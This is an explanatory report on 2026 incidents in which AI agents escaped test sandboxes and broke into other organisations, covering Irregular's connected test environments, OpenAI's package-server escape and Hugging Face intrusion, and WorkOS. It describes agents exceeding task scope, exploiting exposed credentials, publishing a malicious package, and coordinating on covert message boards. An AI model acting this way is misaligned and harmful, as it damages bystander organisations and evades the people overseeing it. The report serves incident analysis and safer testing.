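# Cross-organisational compromise by AI agents: pathways, detection and disclosure

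## What it means for an agent to compromise another organisation

A cross-organisational compromise by an AI agent occurs when an agent run by one organisation breaks into the computer systems of another. The second organisation need not have installed, bought or heard of the agent. In October 2026, an outside security researcher was putting an agent through hacking tests when it left its test environment. Over the open internet, it reached an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which supplies login and identity software to developers, and copied customer records in bulk. WorkOS learned whose agent it was only when the researcher got in touch, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026).

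WorkOS was not the only organisation affected. OpenAI alone has informed more than 100 organisations of security incidents in which its agents acted in ways nobody had intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That figure does not separate break-ins from lesser contacts.

Compromise here means unauthorised access to, alteration of, or damage to another party's systems or data, regardless of the operator's intent or any intent one might ascribe to the agent. One of the definitions in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, likewise covers disclosure, modification, destruction or loss whether "intentional or unintentional". Criminal law is narrower. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires states to make illegal access an offence when it is committed intentionally, and lists interference with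 data and with systems as separate offences. An event can therefore be a compromise without being a crime. WorkOS accepts that nobody intended its data to leave, although it did.

The definition also settles some borderline cases. An agent has still compromised an application if it took over one that never asked for a password, or logged in with a password the owner carelessly published, because neither gives it permission. Probing thousands of machines for a weakness without getting into any is not a compromise. An agent's attack on its own operator, even a serious one, is also outside the definition because it doesn't affect another organisation. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents seized administrator control over parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident.

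### Agents, sandboxes and routes out

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools to carry out a task over many steps. The model receives a task and writes a command. A program called the harness executes the command and returns the output to the model, which writes the next command, and so on until the task is done or the budget runs out. Typical tools are a shell (a text interface for giving a computer instructions), a web browser and the means to write and run code. An evaluation run is one attempt by one agent at one test task, and the transcript is the record of the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs. The runs behind four incidents that Anthropic examined in an alignment assessment each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no human turns in between.

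Operators usually run an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep what runs in it away from other systems. Egress is traffic that leaves the sandbox, or the route it takes out. The simplest sandbox would have no egress, but much ordinary computer work depends on outside software. Programmers download ready-made components, called packages, from public collections called package registries. The main registry for the Python language is PyPI. Members of the public can upload packages to it, and many systems download and install them automatically. A registry can therefore carry a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or data that they fetch and trust.

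OpenAI used an internal server to fetch packages for the agents and keep copies. In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI described this as the only network access that its test environment allowed. The sandbox cannot reach the internet directly, but it can reach the server, which has internet access. A flaw in the server may therefore let an agent send its own traffic to the internet. Such a flaw is a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it when someone exploits it.

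Getting out of one system is different from getting into another, which often requires a credential, meaning a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof that its holder may enter. The system checks only the credential, so an exposed credential, one its owner has left where others can find it, works for a stranger's agent as well as for the owner. Exposed credentials turn up in public code and datasets, which agents can search far faster than a person can.

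### Why laboratories test with safeguards off

Several of the best-documented compromises began in tests of hacking ability, which AI laboratories run before releasing a model. In a common format, the capture-the-flag task, the agent must break into a fictional system and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", by whatever method it finds. Anthropic began running such tests in February 2025 with a set of 40 tasks and has since added others that measure whether a model can find unknown software flaws, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

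The models that customers use come with safeguards, chiefly classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and outputs. A test with the classifiers on would largely measure the classifiers, and would show very little about what hacking the model could do for someone who got past them. So OpenAI and Anthropic both switch the classifiers off for testing, to find the upper limit of the model's ability and use it to decide what protection a release needs.

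In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, "safeguards off" meant that the models ran without the outer layers of classifiers and monitoring. They still had their safety training, which is meant to make a model decline harmful acts. Anthropic concedes that such testing is safe only if the containment holds. When a capable model is instructed to break into something, little besides the sandbox prevents it from reaching other people's computers.

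It is hard to judge from outside how much the missing layers matter. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure that is off limits to it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding the harness and standing instructions from its commercial products could reduce that tendency by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was measuring its own product after the incident, but a drop of that size still suggests that behaviour in a stripped-down test is a poor guide to how often customers' agents will attack off-limits infrastructure. The result is no reason to think that the tests themselves are safe.

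### From the route out to the report

Cases that differ in almost everything else pass through the same six steps. The WorkOS intrusion is small enough to show them all.

1. The agent gains a route out. WorkOS reports that the agent escaped the researcher's isolated testing environment. An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, which could confirm the requests that arrived but hardly what had happened inside the sandbox.
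2. The agent takes an outside system to be a permitted or useful target. WorkOS calls the contact unintended, so the choice of target was apparently the agent's and not the researcher's.
3. The agent obtains access. The sales tool should not have been reachable from the internet, and it accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant for use on their own machines. The first confirmed entry came on October 25.
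4. The agent causes an effect. On October 30 it retrieved records in bulk, with no limit on the rate of its requests to slow it down. They included names and contact details, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and support conversations.
5. Someone notices, or nobody does. WorkOS's telemetry, the logs and measurements that its systems produce about activity on them, raised no timely alarm. An employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system on October 30, after the bulk retrieval had ended.
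6. Someone reports it, or nobody does. WorkOS published a notice and began informing customers on November 2. The researcher came forward between November 3 and 5, which settled the attribution, that is, the question of who had operated the agent.

The second step needs the most care, because "permitted" and "useful" describe different failures. An agent may treat a real company as part of the exercise, or it may go to a system because something there would help with the task, whoever owns it. Transcripts give some evidence of which happened, but not enough to settle it. In July 2026 Anthropic said its models had acted as they did because they believed the real systems were part of a simulation. It later withdrew the strong form of that claim, writing in its alignment assessment that it should not have drawn such conclusions from the models' stated reasoning alone, and that this reasoning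 had leaned towards "simulation" against considerable evidence. So "takes to be permitted" is best read as a description of what an agent wrote and did, since what lay behind it is harder to establish.

Either the operator or the affected organisation can notice a compromise, and either can report it. At WorkOS, the affected organisation noticed before the operator did. In other cases the operator found the intrusion in its own records while the affected organisation had seen nothing, so reporting depended on whether the operator chose to send a notification. Notification here means telling the affected organisation or an authority, as distinct from telling the public. Noticing and reporting are also the only steps that can fail without anyone outside ever knowing. Any count of known compromises therefore includes only cases that at least one side noticed and at least one reported.

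The agent does not always take the first two steps itself. Some operators deliberately give an agent internet access, so the route out exists before the task begins. An attacker both supplies the route and picks the target.

### Four pathways

What went wrong before the intrusion separates the cases into four pathways.

With an open connection, the agent has no barrier to defeat, although the operator believes the sandbox is sealed. In the tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the prompt told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Claude models entered the systems of three organisations.

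A broken boundary, by contrast, is a barrier that the agent got through. That same month, OpenAI's agents exploited a zero-day in the internal package server to reach the internet, then compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

An agent that its operator meant to be online can also use that access outside its scope, the set of systems and actions that its task permits. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer.

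When a malicious person directs an agent to break into another organisation, the agent is doing what its operator intended. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike reports that a group with links to China used agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person steering at key decision points. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine of them.

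Most cases can be classified by asking whether the operator meant the agent to reach the internet and whether the operator wanted the intrusion. If the answer to both is no, the remaining question is whether the agent encountered any barrier.

Incidents that involve the same software or setting can follow different pathways. The group that CrowdStrike describes and the researcher whose agent entered WorkOS both used ARTEX, an open-source framework in which a person sets a goal and agents plan and carry out the attack. Test accidents can be exceeded tasks as well as open connections or broken boundaries. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an exceeded task in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model then took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

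One operator's agents can also reach another organisation by several pathways within weeks. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents, which had internet access through a channel OpenAI provided, found six exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. The agents did not have to break any boundary to do this. OpenAI has no evidence linking the incident to the July intrusion.

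WorkOS is harder to place because "escaped" suggests a broken boundary but can also describe an agent leaving through a forgotten opening. The difference affects who should fix what. An operator can find an open connection beforehand by checking whether the sandbox reaches the internet, but that check will not reveal a zero-day in a trusted server. The pathway explains only why containment failed. Anthropic at first judged its own incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, but now attributes them to both, because the connection should have been closed and the models behaved recklessly once it was open.

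### Five parties

Reports of these incidents tend to speak of "the AI company" and "the victim", which hides several distinct roles.

The operator is the organisation that runs the agent, whether a laboratory, a testing firm, a customer or an attacker. It can usually stop a run and read its transcript. The model developer is the organisation that trained the agent's underlying model, and it decides how the model is trained and which safeguards are released with it. Laboratories that test their own models hold both roles, but in the British test the institute was the operator and Anthropic was the developer.

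A testing contractor builds evaluation environments for a laboratory and sometimes helps to run them. Anthropic uses such contractors because they offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone, and an independent view of its models. But because the two organisations share the boundary around the environment, each may assume that the other has closed the connection to the internet. Anthropic attributes the open internet access in its July incidents to a misunderstanding of this kind.

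The infrastructure host provides the servers, platform or registry through which the event passes. The affected organisation is the one whose systems or data the agent reached without permission. People can easily confuse the two because the host is often better known. During the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a relay. The customer's application was compromised, but Modal, the host, told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The distinction also matters for detection, because the customer and the host may each hold logs that the other lacks.

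One of Anthropic's test runs involved all five roles, divided among four organisations. Anthropic was both the developer of the model, Claude Mythos 5, and the operator. Irregular, the testing contractor, had built the environment. The agent uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the host. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a scanner belonging to the affected organisation, a security company that had no part in the test and routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The agent obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, though it had never picked the company as a target.

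## Tests mistakenly left connected to the internet

The upload to PyPI was one of four incidents that Anthropic has traced to the same fault. In each, machines in Irregular's environment were online although Anthropic had told Claude they were offline. Neither company had checked every network path before the runs began. Both learned of the internet access only in late July 2026, when Anthropic reviewed its transcripts.

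The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag it was asked to retrieve. An agent that got stuck inside the exercise could therefore use the internet connection without breaking any instruction. The false statement about the internet may have made matters worse by giving the agent a reason to treat whatever it reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently if the prompts had included the fact that it was connected.

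The route to the internet varied between tests. Claude Opus 4.7 ran in a sandboxed container that had direct internet access. An internal research model sent its traffic through its assigned target machines, which were online, and Claude Mythos 5 found credentials inside the exercise that opened a way to the internet. Testing only the connection of the agent's own machine could have missed the last two routes.

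A connection alone rarely led to an intrusion. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found intrusions in six. Many of the reviewed runs may have had no working route to the internet, so these figures don't show how often connected runs led to intrusions. They do suggest that an agent usually needed some further reason to leave the test environment.

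### What sent the agents outside

Opus 4.7 came upon a real business because its name was nearly identical to that of the fictional company in the test. The agent's task was to find the name of a particular user of the fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without finding the user's name. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found the real business, whose web application was live on the internet.

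Four runs of this task affected the same business. The agents took application and infrastructure credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic called this the most serious impact of the three incidents it disclosed in July. In its September assessment, it reported that the agent in the most aggressive run had also downloaded every user's email address, collected chat histories and deleted a user's account.

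Mythos 5's exercise files included a fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which listed a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI. Whoever registers such a name first controls what code the company's machines install. Anthropic isn't sure whether the designers intended this as the solution, but finds it plausible. In a sealed environment, registering the package could have harmed only fictional employees. Because the test was connected to the internet, Mythos 5 published the package to the real registry.

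PyPI's registration requirements delayed the agent for most of the run. It had reached the internet by about its thirtieth action and decided on the upload before its seventieth, but it published a working package only after some 1,400. In between, it looked for an email address that PyPI would accept and for a phone number, and tried and failed to find money to pay for one. Someone watching the run would have had more than a thousand actions to stop it.

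Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security vendors inspecting new uploads. That probably limited the damage, but one vendor's scanner leaked credentials that the agent used to enter the vendor's live database. PyPI's security systems removed the package, and the agent was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

The internal research model was attacking a machine with a 24-hour time limit, and the environment shut the machine down during the run. The model then searched for it on the open internet, scanning roughly 9,000 targets, including machines with network addresses close to the old one. It tried to enter several of those machines and got into one, a company's internet-facing application, where it downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

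The fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September, also arose because the target was unreachable. It was the earliest of the four, in January 2026, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The cause was the same: Irregular had built the environment, Anthropic had told the model that it was offline, and the agent left by the same egress path that the research model later used.

This agent gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which cut off its own access to the target. It recognised that the task had become impossible, but the command it used to abandon the task failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times. The agent got into a third party's machine through the internet connection left open in Irregular's environment, found a password in a file there and gained administrator access. It then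 collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter and read one person's personal information.

The January date also means that the fault went unnoticed for about six months.

None of the four break-ins took much skill. The agents got in through weak passwords, passwords left in files, and services that required no login. The research model read credentials from a company's exposed debugging page and used SQL injection, a decades-old technique in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input. Anthropic found no case in which Claude discovered or exploited a complex flaw. The agents were persistent, however. A test of advanced hacking ability can therefore endanger organisations that have only ordinary weaknesses.

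### One contractor, four laboratories

Irregular was also testing models for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and each of them has confirmed a similar case.

OpenAI (2026) describes almost the same sequence as the Opus 4.7 incident. Its models were attempting a capture-the-flag task on machines that had internet access, although the prompt said they did not. The fictional target's name was the same as a real domain. One model exploited a basic flaw in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular found no effect beyond that site's own data, but its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account in early August.

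Meta confirmed its case on August 5. According to CTV News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta had told the model to hack a fictitious company, and that it broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Mann, citing unnamed sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would issue a full retrospective.

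Google's case was the last to become public. The test took place in May, and in September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. One of them had the same name as the fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password to its service, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In two other runs, Gemini searched the web for the target's name, found public repositories containing credentials for companies with different names, and used those credentials to log in.

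Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google says Gemini stopped of its own accord in all three runs once it realised that the services were real. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that Gemini believed the websites were within the scope of the test. This explanation of the cause needs some caution, because Anthropic made much the same claim about Claude in July and withdrew it after examining the transcripts more closely.

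Irregular told Martin (2026) that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later said the Gemini case had the same problem, according to *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

A contractor can spread a fault in this way because it has good reason to reuse its work. Building a realistic network is expensive, and a challenge is more informative when several models have attempted it. If the contractor leaves a connection open in a shared environment, every client laboratory's agents can get out the same way. Each laboratory holds only its own transcripts, so if it finds a problem, it can't tell who else is exposed. Even a laboratory that finds nothing wrong may have been exposed, if its agents happened not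 to use the connection. Only the contractor knows which laboratories used the environment, so they depend on it to warn them.

The reuse may have extended to the challenges. A name collision occurred at all four laboratories, which would be an odd coincidence if each had used a different fictional company. Opus 4.7 also found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" in the business it attacked, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. The accounts may have come from Anthropic's own parallel runs. The laboratories have not named the companies involved, so it is unclear whether agents from several laboratories broke into the same company.

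Not all outside testing seems to have this fault. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is only mildly reassuring because Anthropic's first scan missed the January incident.

### What each fix would have stopped

Anthropic's first step was to stop all cyber evaluations on July 23, the day its reviewers first saw transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It did not yet know what the agents had done. The four incidents had already happened, but the halt kept more agents off machines whose connections nobody understood.

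Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. By August 31, internal and external cyber evaluations were running again under new rules. In the published rules, Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

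Under the new rules, a cyber evaluation runs by default in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. The testing partner must verify this before every evaluation. It should also have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. Humans should supervise this closely, and the model should be told to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic recommends running this escape test without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

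A thorough check would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, and apparently those at the other laboratories too. The check has to cover both the target machines and any credentials left in the exercise, since agents got out through both. This is by far the strongest fix, because it works regardless of the agent's beliefs or goals.

Every prompt should now list the permitted targets and actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the connection is open, while a claim that proves false, as it did here, leaves the agent without a rule.

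In July Anthropic thought that a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether. Its later experiments partly support this. When researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run, the agent acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of replays, but it never did so after they added a forceful note that access was prohibited. Mythos 5 was less dependable. It stopped in 90 per cent of replays if a reminder of the scope came immediately before the action, but in only 40 per cent if the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent may take more than a thousand actions between reading a rule at the top of its prompt and needing to apply it.

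The British institute's test supports the same conclusion. According to OpenAI, the institute had specified which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not, and agents still acted on outside accounts and services. The institute had not, however, explained how the agents could use the internet access it had given them.

Anthropic's published rules do not cover how to name the fictional companies in tests, although such names matched real ones at all four laboratories. Internet standards reserve a few domain endings, including .test and .example, so nobody can register a real website under them. If the fictional companies had used these addresses, agents would have had less reason to mistake a real domain for the target, as Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's model did. Reserved addresses would not have been enough for Gemini, which searched the web for a company's name, so designers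 also need to check that no real business uses the name.

A similar precaution is needed for packages. The designers of the Mythos 5 exercise could have prevented the agent from claiming the missing package's name on PyPI by registering it themselves, with harmless contents.

Partners must now confirm that a challenge can be solved in principle, because agents whose target is offline tend to look for other ways to finish. A check before the run might not have caught either of the lost targets, since the research model's target worked until its time limit expired and the Opus 4.6 agent disabled its own. In these cases, giving the agent a way to quit matters more. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run and explicitly allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, the agent quit every time within four turns of discovering that the target was down.

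*Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, found the apparent lack of real-time monitoring during the tests concerning. Anthropic has since built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's own tests, it reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. The classifiers that protect ordinary customers could not do this job because they react to the opening instructions, which describe an attack, and so block the whole exercise.

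In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its security, which included blocking outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters. The effort did not cover Irregular's environment. Anthropic acknowledges that the work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to the new practices.

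A commitment to test offline helps only if someone checks that the environment is actually disconnected. Both companies already believed it was offline, so a commitment alone would have stopped none of the incidents. Anthropic has promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors, OpenAI has said it will review how it handles outside testing, and Irregular is preparing a white paper on safe testing practice.

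### Realism against containment

Several of these measures make a test less like a real attack. Designers make their simulated networks lifelike because they want to know what a model could do to a real company, and an address ending in .test is an obvious sign of an exercise. An agent given a list of permitted targets has less searching to do than a real attacker, and an agent on a sealed network cannot download the tools that an attacker would.

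The British institute deliberately left the internet on because it wanted agents to find their own tools and to work under conditions closer to an attacker's. It identified 19 events in which models from two laboratories went beyond the scope of the test. Because it was monitoring the connection, it noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and it contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. By contrast, the opening in Irregular's environment lasted for months, partly because everyone assumed it was closed.

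Realism also affects how much a test reveals about a model's restraint, and a completely safe test may not show what the model would do on a real network. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, its newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were fake. They were right, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave outside a simulation.

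Anthropic's compromise is to keep tests offline by default and consider exceptions for unreleased models case by case, based on whether the evaluator can reliably detect and halt an agent that leaves its scope. This puts the burden on whoever wants the connection, which seems right. The trade-off does little to excuse the incidents at Irregular, because the designers had meant those tests to run offline and closing the connection would not have removed any realism they wanted.

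An internal package server can supply outside software without an open internet connection, but OpenAI's agents got out through the company's own server in July.

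## How agents left a closed test and entered Hugging Face

In OpenAI's July tests, unlike those at Irregular, the agents' machines had no direct internet connection. The agents reached the internet through OpenAI's internal package server, which had one.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI hosted the package server itself, using Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog.

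The agents got online through server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets a user make a server send requests to addresses the user chooses. A firewall allows these requests because they come from the server.

Many research workloads also logged in to the Artifactory server with the same credential, and the server did not separate their activity. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another could therefore see what the others had left there.

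### Notes on the package server

Agents had been misusing the server for months by then. OpenAI reports that on May 8 an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that referred to online documents it could not open. The agent tried to make the package server fetch them, which failed but left a file on the server. On May 12 another agent, which was missing a file, left a note asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Starting the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents did not need to exploit a flaw to do any of this, because they were using the shared credential that OpenAI had given them.

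On May 26 agents reached outside addresses through the server, partly by using information from the board. A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights by exploiting a different flaw, in an old part of the server that renews credentials. Over the following days they installed add-ons that let them run their own commands on the server. They generated so much traffic that the server failed late on July 4, and OpenAI's responders discovered the takeover while restoring it.

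OpenAI took the server offline, built a new one, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions. It reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its cyber evaluations the next day.

The repairs addressed the flaw that the responders had found, but agents still shared a server that could reach the internet. The new server rejected three early requests for outside addresses. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the server came online, agents got through it another way and reached an open-source project's public bug tracker.

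The message board returned the same day. This time the agents wrote their messages in the names of folders, which they could create with only the permissions needed to install packages. These agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the earlier board was in use. That model accounted for most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, played a smaller part and ran without its usual classifiers.

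OpenAI supplied transcripts and the board's contents for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the report, more than 50 agents joined what became the main board and exchanged over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one. Agents assigned work to one another, shared tools, and developed signals for claiming a job or calling a halt. Coordination was sometimes poor, and some of it broke down into conflict. Still, what an agent learned now remained available after its run ended, so agents that arrived later could start from the work of hundreds of others.

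### A relay and a storage account

On July 9 an agent took full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection, but the agent then got out through the package server, which was a permitted route.

The agents also found a more convenient base than the package server. A Modal customer was hosting an application for CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. The application ran code that people submitted and required no login. Instructions for attacking it appeared on the message board early on July 9, and by that evening agents had lasting control of the customer's container. They used the container to send requests, store tools and run commands for the rest of the campaign.

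Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the agent had exploited vulnerable code written by the customer, according to Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026). Modal says its platform was not breached. It runs customers' code in isolated containers, so to breach the platform an agent would have had to escape one customer's container and enter Modal's own systems or another customer's. The agents had complete control inside one container, and neither Modal nor OpenAI reports that they got any further. METR gives the same account, although the extent of the security compromise was outside its remit.

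The distinction is sound, but it was of little use to Hugging Face. While isolation between customers protects them from each other, a container with ordinary internet access can still attack someone else.

The other main bystander was a user of a software storage platform, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". On July 9 agents found this user's credentials in a public archive of pasted text. Until July 13 they used the account to store attack tools, stolen credentials and the results of their requests. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents affected the platform beyond that one account. They also used the account to stage a supply-chain attack on OpenAI, replacing a trusted test image on the package server with their own. OpenAI found no sign that any system ran the replacement.

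In late July OpenAI said its agent had also broken into four accounts at four services, which it did not name. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Modal was one of the services. OpenAI's technical report in August described in detail only the Modal customer and the user of Organization 1, so the public record does not identify everyone affected.

### From a dataset to the clusters

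Agents in several runs had concluded that Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tests. On July 10, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the site. It confirmed that the credentials allowed uploads and posted them to the board.

The relay on Modal had no direct network path into Hugging Face's internal systems, but the agents did not need one. Hugging Face accepts datasets from its users, and its own servers, called workers, open and process them, so a malicious dataset reaches the inside of the network by the normal route. Both Hugging Face's processing of user uploads and OpenAI's package fetching acted on input from strangers, and neither company could simply switch its service off.

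Two weaknesses in this processing let the agents in. The first made a worker return some of its own files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. An agent exploited it at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and the credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. METR reports that hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in after a second agent reproduced the technique. The second weakness made a worker treat text in a dataset's configuration as a command. Agents first used it to run their own command at 16:07 UTC the same day.

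The agents then installed a small program on the compromised workers. It regularly checked a public Hugging Face dataset for instructions and uploaded the results, so the agents never had to contact the workers directly.

The workers also held credentials that were valid elsewhere, which an agent used to gain full control of a machine running one of the workers. Shortly before midnight, it obtained a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters (groups of servers run as a single system). The credential revealed about 54 clusters and gave the agent a read-only administrator's view of one. Early on July 12, agents created their own programs in two other connected clusters, one of them with access to the underlying machine. By OpenAI's account, the agents had gone from running code on one worker to administrative and machine-level access across several clusters in under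 13 hours.

Some of Hugging Face's controls worked. A GPT-5.6 agent repeated the attack on a different worker and obtained that machine's temporary credentials, but the system blocked it from using them to list the wider cluster or read the cluster's secrets.

Over the next day and a half, agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, production databases, code repositories and staff messaging. They connected the Modal relay to the private network, which got them past the protections around the source code. On July 13 an agent changed one private code repository, submitted the change as a draft and triggered the repository's automatic checks. Nobody merged the change, but if it had gone into a release, the intrusion could have become a supply-chain attack on Hugging Face's users. Hugging Face reported in its first account of the intrusion, *Security incident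 disclosure* (2026), that its published packages and container images were clean and that it had found no tampering with public models or datasets.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. Until then, the agents had rebuilt it whenever defenders closed a path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. The attack was already fading by the time access was cut off. Around the start of July 12, a large share of the agents' runs had ended at about the same time, including those of all the central coordinators that METR identified, and METR doesn't know why.

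### What the figures count

OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR each published numbers, drawn from different records. Hugging Face's numbers come mostly from its July 27 technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security writer Schneier (2026) reprints the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
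| 41 workers | OpenAI | Hugging Face production servers on which agents ran code |
| 4 code repositories | OpenAI | Hugging Face's private source code that agents downloaded |
| 5 datasets | Hugging Face | Customer content that agents accessed |
| About 17,600 actions | Hugging Face | Agents' actions that Hugging Face could recover, July 9 to 13 |
| About 1,200 agents | METR | Agents that took part in the main message board, July 8 to 13 |
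| Over 70,000 items | METR | Messages and files that agents posted to that board |
| About 700 agents | METR | Agents on the board that joined the attack |

The five datasets belonged to customers and the four repositories to Hugging Face, so the two groups do not overlap. The datasets' names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym and CyberGym. OpenAI describes agents taking the same kind of material, including a private 731 MB CyberGym file, but does not say how many datasets were involved. The only customer records that Hugging Face says the agents read were operational data about search queries.

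The agents took little, given that they had credentials to production databases and internal messaging. The damage to Hugging Face went beyond the stolen files, because it had to rebuild machines and replace the credentials.

Only some of the 17,600 actions took place inside Hugging Face. The company reconstructed them largely from logs that the agents had left on the Modal relay, and the count starts two days before the first successful attack on a worker. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, on the Italian site noze, gives a daily breakdown that places about 4,900 of the actions on July 9 and 10. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reports from Hugging Face's account, but together they produced a working path.

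The actions also can't be divided evenly among METR's 700 agents, because that would give each agent about 25, implausibly few for agents that worked for many hours. Hugging Face probably recovered only part of the activity, and some agents probably contributed through the board without sending commands through the relay. METR's figures are also estimates. METR relied on AI models to sort a very large volume of material, and its counts include agents that may have joined only briefly. It also found that agents communicated through other, less important boards, so the true number in contact with one another may be higher than 1,200.

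The records agree better on timing. The actions Hugging Face recovered peaked on July 11, at 7,677, and METR found that messages on the board peaked the same day. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that a threat-intelligence team that had been monitoring public repositories catalogued 544 files in two repositories where the agents had stored tools and results. The files were uploaded between 17:01 on July 11 and 01:38 on July 12, which fits OpenAI's account of when the agents were extending their access.

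### How the weaknesses joined up

The agents got from the test to Hugging Face's clusters through weaknesses in at least four places. OpenAI let isolated agents share a server with internet access. JFrog's software had flaws unknown to JFrog. A Modal customer ran an application that let anyone run code without logging in. Hugging Face processed uploaded data on workers whose credentials worked in other parts of its network. Along the way, the agents used exposed credentials to upload datasets and store files.

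None of these would have looked to the people responsible for it like a route from OpenAI to Hugging Face. The Modal customer had no connection to OpenAI's tests, and Hugging Face had no reason to think that a package server at another company affected its security. Organisations usually review their own systems one weakness at a time, and a missing login on a benchmark application may seem minor. It became serious because agents elsewhere were looking for a computer to launch an attack from.

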